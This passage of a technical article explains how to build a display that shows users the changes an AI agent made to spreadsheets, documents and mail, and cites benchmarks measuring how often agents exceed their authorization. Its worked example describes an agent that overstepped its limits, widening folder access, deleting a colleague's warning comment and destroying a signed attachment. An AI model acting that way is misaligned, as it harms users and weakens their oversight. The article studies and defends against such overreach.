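| Mixed formatting within a cell, such as one red word | Lost unless the program asks to keep it | The library's tutorial |
| Formulas | Replaced by their last results if the program opened the file in values-only mode | Follows from the tutorial's description of that mode |
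| Extended conditional formatting, and slicers (clickable filter buttons) | Removed | Warnings that users quoted |
| Validation that takes its list from another sheet | Removed | Several user reports |
| Sparklines (charts within a cell), timelines, extended protected ranges | Probably removed | openpyxl lists them with the extensions above |

Two users reported that openpyxl removed drop-down lists from workbooks that kept the choices on a separate sheet. In *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, Leah's drop-downs took their choices from a sheet called "lookups". After openpyxl saved the file, the drop-downs and the notes attached to them were gone. The drop-downs survived when she typed the choices into the rule itself, separated by commas. *Openpyxl loses data validations referencing lists of cells for drop-downs* describes the same loss in a workbook that kept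 its choices on a hidden sheet.

An agent can affect a sheet without editing it. In *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation*, a user lost validation on a sheet that their program hadn't changed. St. Louis (2017), in *Slicer list extension" warning message*, received the warning about slicers while working on a different sheet. An agent asked to correct one figure on the first sheet could therefore disable the drop-downs on the fifth, and its action log would contain only the correction.

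These are individual reports, some of them old, and later versions of the library may behave differently. A developer can check the installed version with the test in Maurer's *List-Data-Validation lost from source file*, which opens a workbook and saves it again without changing anything. Comparing the two files shows what the library loses by itself:

```
library_changes = diff(original, original reopened and saved)
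other_changes   = diff(original, agent's version) ∖ library_changes
```

The user needs to see both sets, because a missing drop-down causes the same problems no matter what removed it. Separating them helps the developer, who can fix the first set by changing how the agent saves files.

The test would also help explain the missing rule on cell D9. That rule is a plain number range, but the reports concern lists stored on another sheet. If D9's rule is still there after the test, the library did not remove it. The agent may instead have removed the rule to enter a figure, or copied the values into a new workbook, which would drop every validation rule.

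The display can also miss validation rules if it uses openpyxl to take its snapshots. When Leah used the library to list a sheet's validation rules, the list left out those that referred to another sheet. A display that relied on that list would report no change even though the drop-downs had stopped working. The display should read the worksheet's part of the file directly, including the extension blocks.

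openpyxl's warnings are useful here, because a program can search the output of the agent's scripts for the words "will be removed" and include the result in the display. But the absence of a warning proves little. An agent's script can turn warnings off, and the tutorial's note about shapes doesn't mention one.

An agent can avoid most of these losses by editing the workbook in Excel or through Microsoft's programming interface for workbooks stored online. It can also replace only the worksheet part it needs to change and leave the rest of the archive unchanged. This takes more care, since the parts refer to one another, but it keeps features that the agent's software doesn't support. Helfer suggested something similar in *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, after openpyxl altered the charts in a complex report.

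### How missing validation leads to bad entries

Suppose that in November a colleague types 420,000 in cell D9 when she means 42,000. Without the old limit, the cell accepts the number and the budget is 378,000 too high. If she types "42,000 est." instead, Excel stores it as text, `SUM` ignores it, and the total is 42,000 too low. People are unlikely to trace either mistake to a change an agent made in October.

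Lost drop-downs cause errors that are harder to see. If a column once accepted only names from a list of suppliers and someone types "Nothern Freight", a formula that totals the costs for "Northern Freight" will leave that row out. Each cell looks reasonable on its own, and the misspelling affects only the summary.

A validation rule can also stay in the file but stop working. *Validation rules are just not working from Openpyxl 3.1.0* describes a drop-down created with a newer version of openpyxl. The list still appeared, but Excel accepted entries that weren't on it without warning. Each Excel rule has a separate setting that turns the error message on or off, and some message styles let people keep an invalid entry. Google Sheets can similarly either reject an invalid entry or only warn about it. A program that compares only the lists of allowed values would miss changes to these settings,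 so it should compare every setting in the rule and the cells the rule covers.

A cell can hold invalid data even when its validation rule is intact. Excel checks what people type, but it doesn't check values that a program writes into the file, and pasting a cell can replace the rule with whatever the copied cell had. An agent could put 75,000 in D9 and leave the 0-to-50,000 rule in place. After the task, the program should test each cell the agent changed against the rule that cell had before. If D9 had lost its rule, the display could read "This cell used to accept only numbers from 0 to 50,000. It now accepts anything." If the agent also entered a value that the old rule would have refused, the display should show that value next to the rule.

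## Altered properties, deleted comments and missing attachments

When the agent deletes the comment "Rebate not agreed yet, check before sending", the figures in the budget stay the same, but the finance manager loses a warning about using them. Comments, properties and attachments affect how people use a document or message. Office files and mail services store them apart from the text, so a program has to compare each one separately.

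### Comparing two versions of a file part by part

In its instructions for building a Word file by hand, Microsoft puts the standard properties in two small files inside the archive. `core.xml` holds details such as the author, title and status, and `app.xml` holds others such as the company and page count. A third file holds custom properties, which an organization or its software defines for its own use (a contract number, for instance). A developer can remove the properties without changing the text, which Microsoft presents as a benefit of the format.

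To compare two versions, a program can follow these steps:

1. Open both archives and list their parts by following the relationships between them. The main text is usually in `word/document.xml`, but OpenOffice warns developers not to rely on that name.
2. Pair the parts by role, such as comments with comments, and report any part that exists in only one version.
3. Calculate a fingerprint of each part and skip the pairs that match.
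4. Read the remaining pairs as records. Compare properties by name, text by paragraph, and comments by author, time and wording.
5. Leave out differences that have no effect on a reader.

Microsoft's *Get the contents of a document part from a package* gives code for reading a single part, using the comments part as an example.

The fourth step needs care because the same text can be stored in different ways. A Word paragraph consists of runs, which Microsoft defines as regions of text with a common set of properties. "Payment is due in 30 days" may be one run in the earlier file and three in the later one but look the same on the page. The program should join the runs before comparing the words, and compare the formatting separately.

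Deleting a comment also changes the main text part, which contains markers for where each comment begins and ends. A program that stopped at the third step would report that the text had changed. If the program also compares the words, it can tell that only the comment is gone.

The same procedure works for the budget workbook. Excel stores the newer comments, which people can reply to, in a separate part of the file from the older notes, so a program that reads only the notes could miss the warning about the rebate.

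### What Word and Google Docs record

Word's Track Changes marks insertions, deletions and formatting changes while it is on. It does not cover comments, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*, so a deleted comment leaves no mark. The Reviewing Pane counts only the remaining comments. If the agent deleted one of a contract's five comments, the pane would show four, and the reader would have to remember the earlier number to notice the deletion.

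Track Changes also depends on the agent working through Word. An agent that edits the archive directly leaves no marks unless its code writes them, even if the owner has locked tracking with a password. The agent can also turn tracking off for everyone, because that setting is stored in the file. The document would look the same, but colleagues' later edits would go unmarked, so a display should report any change to the setting.

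Word's Compare command works from two saved versions and doesn't need change tracking. Microsoft's *Application.CompareDocuments Method (Word)*, an older reference for programmers, lists options for comparing formatting, capitalization, white space, tables, headers, footnotes, text boxes, fields and comments. All are on by default, but none covers document properties. The program running the comparison can also set the name Word attributes the changes to, so the name on a mark is not evidence of who made the edit.

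Compare can also miss that an agent has accepted an earlier tracked change. According to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*, Compare treats tracked changes in the original as accepted. Suppose a colleague proposes deleting a penalty clause from a contract as a tracked change, and the agent accepts it. Compare treats the clause as already deleted, so it finds no difference. A part-by-part comparison would find a pending deletion in the earlier file and none in the later one.

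Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document's text, but Google doesn't count metadata changes as revisions, so version history won't show a changed label. Drive stores comments as separate records, which a program should read directly.

| Method | Text | Comments | Properties and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word's Track Changes | Edits made in Word while tracking is on | Not covered | Not covered |
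| Word's Compare | Differences between two files, with the original's tracked changes treated as accepted | Covered by default | No option |
| Google Docs version history | Earlier versions | Read from Drive's comment records | Not covered |
| Part-by-part comparison | All differences between two files | Covered, if the program reads every comment part | Covered, except labels that the service keeps outside the file |

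### Which properties matter

Saving a Word file normally changes its last-modified time and revision number, so a display can leave these changes out. Evotec's *Compare-OfficeWordDocument* describes a command that compares Word files and can ignore "volatile metadata", but a developer should check which properties that option covers before using it.

| Property | What a change can do | How to show it |
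|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | Add or remove encryption, restrict who can open the file, or change a marking such as "Confidential" | Always, near the top |
| Retention label | Change how long the organization keeps the file, or when it deletes it | Always, with the old and new periods |
| Status, such as "Draft" or "Final" | Lead colleagues to treat the file as approved | Always |
| Custom property | Depends on the software that reads it | Always, with the old and new values |
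| Author or company | Show recipients a different name, or affect searches by author | Near the top if the file is going outside the organization |
| Title or keywords | Affect search results | In the details |
| Last-modified time, revision number, editing time | Usually nothing | Leave out |

Users can rarely tell from a label's name what the label does. If the agent changes a file from "Restricted" to "General", the user may not know that their organization encrypts "Restricted" files but not "General" ones. The display could instead say, "This file is no longer encrypted. Anyone who gets a copy can open it." To show this, the program has to look up the label's settings, because the same label name can have different effects in different organizations.

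Sensitivity and retention labels also need different checks. A Word file stores its sensitivity label either among its custom properties or in a separate part of the file, so the program has to check both places. SharePoint and OneDrive keep the retention label outside the file. An agent could cut a contract's retention period from seven years to one, and copies downloaded before and after the change might still be identical. The program should read this label from the service before and after the task.

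A program can find label changes in Drive's activity feed. For Microsoft 365, a developer should apply, change and remove each kind of label on a test file and check which actions appear in the administrators' audit log. If the display can't use that log, it still has to read the labels directly.

Emails can have labels of this kind too. Google's *REST Resource* describes classification labels on Gmail messages in Workspace accounts. They are separate from the ordinary labels people use to organize mail, so a snapshot of only the ordinary ones would miss a change in classification.

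### Deleted, resolved and edited comments

Resolving a comment marks the discussion as finished. Word and Google Docs make a resolved comment less prominent but keep its text, and a user can reopen it. Deleting a comment removes the text, along with any replies if it was the first in a thread. If a display reported both changes as "comment removed", the manager would either think a resolved comment was gone or expect to be able to reopen a deleted one.

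Word stores a comment's text and its resolved status in different parts of the file, so a program that reads only the comments part would miss the change when the agent resolves a comment.

An edited comment can do more harm than a deleted one. If the agent changed the warning to "Rebate agreed", the comment could still show the colleague's name and the original date, because a program that edits the file directly can change only the text. The manager would then rely on something her colleague never wrote. The display should show both versions and name the agent as the editor if the action log supports that.

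In the budget case, the display needs to show the deleted comment's full text, its author and whether it was open: "The agent deleted an open comment by your colleague: 'Rebate not agreed yet, check before sending.'" A message such as "1 comment deleted" would leave out the colleague's warning, which is why the deletion matters to the manager. Drive can still list a deleted comment but no longer provides its text, so the display has to take the text from the earlier snapshot.

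If the program restores a deleted comment by posting its text again through Drive, the new comment appears under the account that posted it, so the program should add the original author's name and the original date to the text.

Ranking deleted comments by importance is risky because a search for "do not send" would find some conditions on a document's use but miss others, such as "Legal still has this one." Most tasks will remove only a few comments, so the display can show them all in full. If an agent deletes forty, the display can list the open ones first and put the resolved ones behind a link.

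Some organizations can prevent these deletions with Microsoft's Rights Management Services, which limits what each person can do with a document. In Word files that use it, only people with "Full control" can delete comments or turn Track Changes on or off, according to Microsoft's *Word Track Changes functionality disabled when Rights Management Services (RMS) is applied*. This helps only if the agent has its own account without "Full control", since an agent that signs in as the manager has the same rights she does.

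### How an attachment leaves a message

Microsoft's *Remove or delete attachments in Outlook* explains that people using new Outlook or Outlook on the web can't remove an attachment from a message they sent or received without deleting the whole message. Classic Outlook on the desktop lets them remove the file and keep the rest. For an important email, Microsoft suggests that users save the images, forward themselves the email without the images and delete the original.

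An agent can get around this limit. Microsoft's *Delete attachment* describes a single call that removes a file from a message and requires permission to read and change mail. Glama's *delete-mail-attachment*, an entry in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes a tool that does the same and marks it as destructive. The agent supplies only the identifiers of the message and the attachment, and a successful call returns an empty response. The action log may therefore lack the file name, which can no longer be retrieved from the service after the call.

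In Gmail, by contrast, a message "cannot be changed" once it exists, according to Google's *Gmail API overview*. Even when a program updates a draft, Gmail destroys the message inside it and replaces it with a new one, as Google explains in its guide to drafts. To remove the signed price list from a received message, an agent has to add a new copy without the file, then delete the original or move it to the trash. The copy can have the same sender, subject and date, so the mailbox may look the same as before.

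A state diff of the Gmail mailbox would show one message added and another deleted or moved to the trash. The program can connect them by comparing the sender, date, subject and Message-ID, an identifier that mail software writes into a message's header. The display can then show that the agent removed a price list from a message the manager received in February. If the agent used the forwarding method Microsoft suggests for Outlook, the copy would come from the manager herself and have a new date, so the program would have to rely more on the text to match the messages.

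### Keeping a list of attachments

To detect these removals, the program needs a list of the files attached to each message before and after the task. For every file it records the name, the size and a *content hash*, which is a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents:

```
files(m) = {(name, size, hash) for each attachment of message m}
removed  = files_before(m) ∖ files_after(m)
added    = files_after(m) ∖ files_before(m)
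```

In Gmail, `files_after(m)` comes from the copy that replaced the original. If "prices.pdf" appears in both `removed` and `added` with different hashes, the agent replaced its contents. If the hash is the same but the name has changed, the agent renamed the file. The comparison uses hashes because a replacement can have the same name and size as the original file.

For Outlook mail, Microsoft lists an attachment's properties as its name, size, type, identifier, time of last change and whether it is inline, meaning part of the message body. The properties don't include a hash, so the program has to calculate one after downloading the contents with the call described in Microsoft's *Get attachment*. An attached email can contain its own attachments, which the same call can retrieve down to 30 levels.

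Inline files are often logos from email signatures, so a display can list them last. It shouldn't omit them, because people also paste scans of receipts and contracts into messages.

The program can collect attachment names and sizes for the messages the agent can access, then calculate hashes only for attachments in messages the agent is about to change. If a file is removed, the program can use its hash to look for the same file elsewhere in the mailbox. If the supplier sent the price list twice, the display can link to the other copy.

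### Getting the file back

In Exchange, the mail service behind business Outlook accounts, removing an attachment can be harder to undo than deleting the whole message. A deleted message normally goes to the Deleted Items folder. After it leaves that folder, the user can still recover it for 14 days by default, or up to 30 if an administrator extends this, according to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*. When an agent removes only the attachment, the message stays in its folder, so there is no deleted message to recover.

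Exchange saves the original version of a changed message only if the mailbox is on hold, a setting that organizations use to preserve evidence for legal cases. Removing an attachment should also trigger this. Microsoft is inconsistent about whether a retention policy has the same effect. Users can't see the saved copy, so the manager would have to ask an administrator for it. Exchange removes the copy when the hold ends.

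| What the agent did | What remains | Who can recover the file |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole Exchange message | The message, in Deleted Items and then for 14 to 30 days | The user |
| Removed the attachment, mailbox on hold | A saved original that users can't see | An administrator |
| Removed the attachment, no hold or policy | The message without the file | Nobody, unless another copy exists |
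| Replaced a Gmail message and put the original in the trash | The original, until Gmail empties the trash | The user |
| Replaced a Gmail message and permanently deleted the original | The copy without the file | Nobody, unless another copy exists |

Gmail's delete call takes effect immediately and can't be undone, and Google advises developers to use the trash call instead. A display for Gmail should distinguish the two, because the manager can restore the price list herself only if the agent used the trash call.

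A mailbox hold has also failed to protect attachments in the past. Petri's *Outlook Flaw Compromises Exchange Online Native Data Protection* describes a January 2020 test on a held mailbox. The tester sent a message with a Word document attached, then removed the document using desktop Outlook in its usual cached mode, which works on a local copy of the mailbox. The message shrank from 31.71 KB to 16 KB, but Exchange did not save the original. Exchange did save it when Outlook worked directly on the server.

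Microsoft may have fixed this fault since then. Petri also asked whether programs that use Microsoft Graph could bypass the protection, and many agents would remove attachments through Graph. An administrator who relies on holds should have an agent remove a file from a test message, then look for the original.

Other people's mailboxes are sometimes the best source of a missing file. A file sent within an organization probably survives in a colleague's mail, but as Petri points out, the organization may have only one copy of a message from outside. The manager could ask the supplier for the price list again, but that would be awkward if the two companies later disagreed about the prices.

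### When the attachment is a link

Sometimes the "attachment" is only a link to a file in OneDrive, SharePoint or Drive. If the agent deletes that file or changes who can open it, the message's record, size and list of attachments stay the same, so the method above doesn't detect the change.

Such files may also be missing from the list of attachments. According to Microsoft's *Inserting a link as an attachment has changed in Outlook Desktop* (2024), Outlook now puts a link to a OneDrive or SharePoint file in the body of the email instead of adding it as an attachment. The web version changed in 2022 and the first desktop versions by February 2024. Older messages can still have links stored as attachments, but even these may not appear in the list. In *Graph API Event's referenceAttachment not showing*, a developer, ram ra (2025), reported that Microsoft Graph's list for a calendar event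 contained the attached files but not those in OneDrive. Another user described the same problem with an email.

A program can start from the files instead. It can use the action log and state diff to find which files the agent deleted, moved, edited or restricted, then search the manager's mail for links to them. A sharing link often contains a token in place of the file's name, so a search for "price list" could miss it. The program should save all of a file's existing links before the agent deletes the file, because they may be unavailable afterward.

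The program should then use the manager's account to check in Drive or OneDrive whether each affected file is still available. It should not do this by opening every link in her mail, since opening some links confirms an order or cancels a subscription. The display could read, "The price list linked in your February message no longer opens. The agent moved the file to the trash." If the manager sent the link to others, the display should also show that it may have stopped working for them.

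If the agent edits the linked file, the link still works but opens the edited version. An email may say "Here are the prices we agreed" and link to a list that the agent has since updated. Microsoft warns that even its tool for collecting legal evidence retrieves the current version of a linked file by default. An organization can use a retention label to preserve each version when someone shares it, but must set this up in advance. Microsoft (2025) also plans to preserve shared versions for people whose accounts are on hold, but this feature was still in development on 5 October 2026.

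Without such a copy, the file's version history may still contain the text the sender meant. The program can look for the last version saved before the email's date and show it next to the current one. If the file belongs to the supplier, the manager's account may not have access to earlier versions, in which case the program can show only that the file has changed since the email arrived.

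## Telling requested changes from unrequested ones

The display should separate *authorized changes*, which are those the user asked for or the request plainly requires, from the rest. A full list of what the agent did to the budget and the mail might have fifty entries, most of them new figures and archived messages that the finance manager wanted. If the display lists them all alike, she has to compare each entry with her request, and she could easily miss the entry for the deleted comment.

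### Subtracting the authorized changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* provides a method for doing this. Its benchmark, SABENCH, records every successful write, meaning every call that changes stored data. Each record gives the tool, the action, the item, the fields that changed, and whether the change reaches anyone outside the workspace. A program then subtracts the writes that the user authorized:

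```
unauthorized = successful writes ∖ (explicit ∪ implied)
```

The sign ∪ means "together with". The researchers wrote a narrow explicit set for each task in advance. For example, permission to reschedule one meeting in a weekly series doesn't cover canceling the series. The implied set only allows marking a message as read when the agent has also replied to it, moved it or handled it similarly. No calendar or ticket change counts as implied.

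In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a software timeout. The explicit set contains one write, the reply. A support ticket about the same complaint is also open, and four of the 11 models added a comment to it. A colleague might find the comment useful, but the program reports it as unauthorized because the user asked only for a reply.

SABENCH, like Agent-Diff's closed-world rule, counts anything unexplained against the agent. But SABENCH checks the writes themselves, so it also catches changes that the agent later reversed.

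### How often agents went beyond the request

Each model ran once on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of these, 45 had an ambiguous request, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two messages with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, so any write before asking counted as unauthorized.

| Runs | Number | Share with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|---|
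| All | 2,211 | 15.2% |
| Ambiguous tasks | 495 | 38.8% |
| Unambiguous tasks | 1,716 | 8.4% |
| Met the user's goal, all tasks | 1,972 | 12.8% |
| Met the user's goal, unambiguous tasks | 1,477 | 4.1% |

The 12.8% figure mostly measures how often agents guessed when they should have asked. Ambiguous tasks had no goal to check, so all 495 runs on them counted as meeting the goal, and 192 of the 252 runs behind the figure came from these tasks. The 4.1% figure is a better estimate of how often an agent does the job and also does something extra.

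Rates ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models. Rates were about twice as high for items that belonged to a series or thread, or had related items in another tool, as for items that stood alone or mainly involved outside recipients. The budget belongs to the first group because it has related mail.

SABENCH has no tools for sharing, mail rules or settings, so its results show that agents overreach but not how often they make hidden changes.

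A benchmark with newer models supports the same conclusion. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. Every task included some pressure to overstep, so these rates don't represent everyday use either.

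The researchers counted only the out-of-scope actions they had defined in advance for each task. A change display can't rely on such a list, because nobody would have predicted that the agent would delete a comment about a rebate. Subtracting the requested changes from all the changes the agent made still reveals the deletion.

### When a request implies a change

SABENCH's implied set is too small for a request like "prepare the Q3 budget for the supplier". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, has a more general test. Under this test, an assistant may pursue goals only in ways "directly stated or logically dictated" by its instructions. The *Model Spec* also lists expanding permissions among the side effects an assistant should minimize.

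A request can require a certain kind of change, but the agent can make a larger one than it needs. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's authorized scope as the smallest set of tools that can satisfy the request. If two sets are equally small, it uses the one that exposes fewer kinds of personal data. The study measured unnecessary reads of private data, not writes, but the same principle works for sharing. If the agent is to share the budget online with the supplier's contact, the request implies only read access to that one workbook for that person.

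Agents also have to fill in details that users leave out. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, treats filling in these details as authorized. An agent adding an event to a calendar may take the address from a booking confirmation. But if the confirmation also tells the agent to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, forwarding it is a new disclosure that the user didn't authorize. Even if the user says "do what Ella tells you," that doesn't by itself authorize a payment to Ella.

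The same distinction could arise with the budget. Suppose the supplier had written, "Please give the Q3 partners group access." The agent can take the supplier's address from that email, but the email isn't authorization to give the group access, because the manager didn't write it. The display should still mention the email, since it explains why the agent made the change.

### Sorting the six changes

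A change is *requested* if the manager's words call for it, and *implied* if the agent can't carry out the request without it and no smaller change would do. It is *unrequested* if no reasonable reading of the request calls for it. Any other change is *unclear*.

| Hidden change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Q3 partners" added to the folder | Implied for the supplier's contact; unrequested for everyone else | The supplier has to be able to open the budget, but a 60-person group doesn't |
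| Mail rule for "invoice" | Unrequested | "Tidy the related mail" covers messages she already has, while the rule acts on future mail from anyone |
| Row 14 hidden | Unclear | She may not want the supplier to see the freight cost, or she may want it itemized |
| Validation removed from D9 | Unrequested | The new figures can go in without it |
| Comment deleted | Unrequested | The supplier needn't see it, but the agent could have left it out of a copy |
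| Price list removed from an old message | Unrequested | Tidying mail doesn't require destroying a signed document |

None of the six is requested outright, although the new figures in the workbook are. A program can't always give a record a single class, as the group shows. If the supplier's contact is among the 57 people who gained access, the other 56 people's access is unrequested, and so is everyone's access to the rest of the folder.

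Deleting the comment is the hardest change to classify. It could be marked unclear, like hiding row 14, because people often remove internal remarks before a file leaves the company. But the manager can unhide the row at any time, whereas her colleague's warning is gone from the only workbook she has.

Looser rules would give a shorter list, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* also recalculated its results under several. Ignoring any extra change to an item that the request already covers lowered the overall rate from 15.2% to 13.3%. But in the budget case, this rule would leave out the hidden row, the missing validation and the deleted comment, since all three affect the workbook the manager asked the agent to prepare. Counting only writes that outsiders can see lowered the rate to 7.6%, but would leave out the mail rule and the missing price list.

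### If users rarely state their limits

The manager never said "don't create mail rules", and few users would, so any boundary is partly the designer's guess. There is evidence that agents overstep more often when limits are unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent went out of scope in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it.

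A designer can reduce the guessing by having the agent propose limits before it starts. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists the bookings it intends to make and a $4,000 budget for the user to confirm. A display could compare the agent's changes with such a list. The user has to answer one question per task. Even then, a manager who confirms a plan for the budget may not think to rule out mail rules.

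When SABENCH told three models to stop and ask before any external write, or any write to an item the user hadn't named, unauthorized writes fell by 52% to 71%. The share of runs that met the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

The objection is partly right about the boundary. In an audit of SABENCH, three people judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a majority on 78, and the majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72. In the other six cases, the majority accepted a write that was marked as unauthorized in the benchmark. So the benchmark's boundary is stricter than the reviewers', but it isn't arbitrary. The reviewers reached no majority on whether the user had authorized the remaining 28 writes.

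Changes like those 28 belong in an "unclear" class, so that the display can show the manager a question instead of a guess. Answering takes her attention, and at the audit's rate of 26%, a list of fifty changes would give her 13 questions. The real number should be much lower, because the researchers picked writes from tasks designed to tempt agents, and most entries in an ordinary list are clearly requested. A designer can also combine related changes into one question, such as "Should the supplier see the freight cost?"

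### Changes never taken as implied

For a few changes, a wrong guess is too costly to leave to interpretation. A display should report them as unrequested unless the user specifically asked for them:

- forwarding mail outside the organization, whether by a rule or a setting
- access for anyone with the link, or for outsiders whom the request doesn't identify
- a new delegate or a new owner
- permanent deletion of something that has no other copy

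Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar defaults for an automatic check on the agent's actions, including blocks on sending internal data outside and causing irreversible loss. If a user says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project), the check blocks the agent from deleting the copies on a shared server, because the request was vague and the deletion is permanent.

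The list doesn't prohibit anything. If the manager says "forward my mail to my assistant's private address while I'm away", forwarding is a requested change. A warning is a false alarm only when the user wanted one of these changes and didn't say so. For example, a teacher who asks an agent to "share the timetable with the parents" may well expect a public link, and a warning about it would then be needless.

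Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with sharing or forwarding, but one experiment gives a rough idea. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that attempted seven actions beyond its task. Depending on the approval system, 84% to 100% of those asked allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, so a warning about the call would have been a false alarm for most of them. Only 21% to 48% allowed a public post saying the user was traveling, the closest of the seven actions to creating a public link.

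These percentages probably overstate what people want, because the participants had nothing at stake and some people approve out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Still, the airport call shows that an unrequested change may be welcome, so the display should label it "You didn't ask for this" rather than call it a mistake.

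Letting users write the list themselves is unlikely to work. Yan asked 35 of the participants to set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16.

Given a record of which changes the user named, a program can check most of this list with fixed rules. The other changes require interpreting the request, which in practice a language model will have to do. The model should receive the manager's messages and the list of changes, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its classifier (the model that decides whether to block an action) so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

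In Anthropic's tests of such a judge, a quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding a more careful second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, a task with fifty changes would produce about four false alarms with the first pass alone, while using both would produce about one every five tasks. The figures come from programming work, and the set of real cases contained only 52 actions, so they are better used as a guide to the trade-off than as a forecast.

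In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user said authorized the action. A model could make the same mistake with the budget by treating "tidy the related mail" as permission to remove the price list. The fixed list prevents this for the most harmful changes, because the program checks for a specific request and ignores general ones. For other changes, a display can have more false alarms than Anthropic's check, because it runs after the task and a needless flag only gives the manager an extra line to read instead of stopping the agent's work.

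## Writing a change display that a non-technical user can act on

By this point, the program has identified what the agent changed and which changes the finance manager asked for. It still has to show this to her, and she doesn't know what a permission record is. She wants to send the budget to the supplier this afternoon.

People had a similar problem with shared documents long before agents edited them. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) describes what someone needs to know when they return to a document that colleagues have been editing. They first want to know whether anything is different, and finding out should take almost no effort. They may then ask where the changes are, who made them, what changed, how, when and why. The framework works well as a checklist for a change display, though it is not an experimental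 result.

"How" can mean the steps that led to a change or only the difference between start and finish. The manager needs the difference first, because the order of the agent's calls won't help her decide anything. The display should also report any access that the agent granted and then withdrew, which wouldn't appear in that difference. "Why" is harder to answer. Tam and Greenberg expected that people would usually have to write down their reasons, because computers couldn't work them out. An agent can always write a reason, but it may be wrong, so the display should keep it in the details and label it as the agent's explanation.

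### Two displays of the same changes

Suppose the manager uses Drive and Gmail, "Q3 partners" can read the folder but not edit it, and the program saved the old workbook and the old email before the agent altered them. Besides the six hidden changes, the agent updated 18 figures and archived 26 emails. A poor display lists the records that changed:

```
✓ Task completed successfully. 51 records updated.

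folder.permissions     added      type: group, role: reader
settings.filters       added      query: "invoice", removeLabelIds: INBOX, UNREAD
sheet1.row.13.hidden   false → true
sheet1.D9.validation   removed
sheet1.comments        1 removed
message 18d7a          moved to trash
message 19c4f          added
sheet1.C7              4200 → 4500
... 43 more
settings.delegates     no changes
```

A better display of the same task could look like this:

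> **The budget is updated. Please look at six other changes, three of them before you send it.**
>
> You asked: "Prepare the Q3 budget for the supplier and tidy the related mail."
>
> **Before you send the budget**
>
> 1. **57 more people can open the budget folder.** The agent added the group "Q3 partners", which raised the number from 4 to 61. Anyone who joins the group later can open the folder too. The supplier needs access, but you didn't ask to share it with anyone else.
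> *See who they are · Share only the workbook, with the supplier's contact only*
> 2. **The agent deleted an open comment by your colleague:** "Rebate not agreed yet, check before sending." You didn't ask for this.
> *See where it was · Put it back*
> 3. **Row 14 (Freight, 300) is now hidden.** The total of 1,500 still includes it, and the supplier can unhide it. Should the supplier see the freight cost?
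> *Show the row · Keep it hidden*
>
> **Other changes you didn't ask for**
>
> 4. **New emails containing "invoice" will skip your inbox and be marked as read.** This would have happened to 46 emails in the last 30 days, eight of them not from the supplier.
> *See the eight · Apply only to the supplier · Delete the rule*
> 5. **A signed price list is missing from an email you received in February.** We will keep a copy until 6 November.
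> *Open the price list · Put it back*
> 6. **Cell D9 now accepts anything.** It used to accept only numbers from 0 to 50,000.
> *Go to the cell · Restore the limit*
>
> **Changes you asked for:** 18 figures updated, 26 emails archived. *See all 44*
>
> **Also checked, no changes found:** automatic forwarding, automatic replies, hidden sheets, the workbook's author and title.
>
> **Not checked:** folders other than the budget folder, and who else can read your mailbox, because Google doesn't let this app see that list. *Check in Gmail settings*

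Everything in the poor version is accurate except the last line, yet the manager could do very little with it. To turn the state diff into the better display, a program can follow these steps:

1. Combine the records that belong to one change. The missing price list appears in the diff only as one email in the trash and one new email.
2. Describe the effect. Say who can now do something they couldn't do before, or what will happen from now on. The 57 people come from the access count, the 46 emails from replaying the rule, and the total from recalculating the workbook.
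3. Give the earlier state. Sixty-one readers may be normal for a shared folder, but the manager can see that a rise from 4 to 61 is not.
4. Use the names and numbers that the user sees on screen. The poor version calls the freight row 13 because it counts from zero, and a manager who looked at row 13 would find nothing wrong.
5. Group repeats, but only if they have the same effect. If the agent shares 12 files with the supplier's contact and also opens one of them to anyone with the link, that file needs its own line.
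6. Order the changes, and give each one a way to inspect it and a way to reverse it. A button labeled "Delete the rule" is clearer than "Undo".
7. Write the headline last, from the number of changes the user needs to look at. The poor version's headline counts 51 records, most of which she wanted.

A developer can write one sentence for each kind of change and have the program fill in the names and numbers. This is safer than having a language model write a summary, which could omit or understate a change. Sooner or later, the diff will contain a change that none of these sentences cover. The display should then show the message "The agent changed a setting in this file that we can't describe" and link to the raw record.

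### Choosing the order

A change should appear higher in the list if it reaches people outside the organization, if it keeps having effects or is hard to reverse, or if the user didn't ask for it. The new group meets all three criteria, so it comes first.

The comment, the mail rule, the price list and cell D9 tie because each has two properties. The program can order them by how soon they could do harm. The missing comment could cause a mistake this afternoon, and the rule will act on the next invoice. The price list reaches the point in November when it can no longer be recovered, and D9 matters only when someone types a wrong number.

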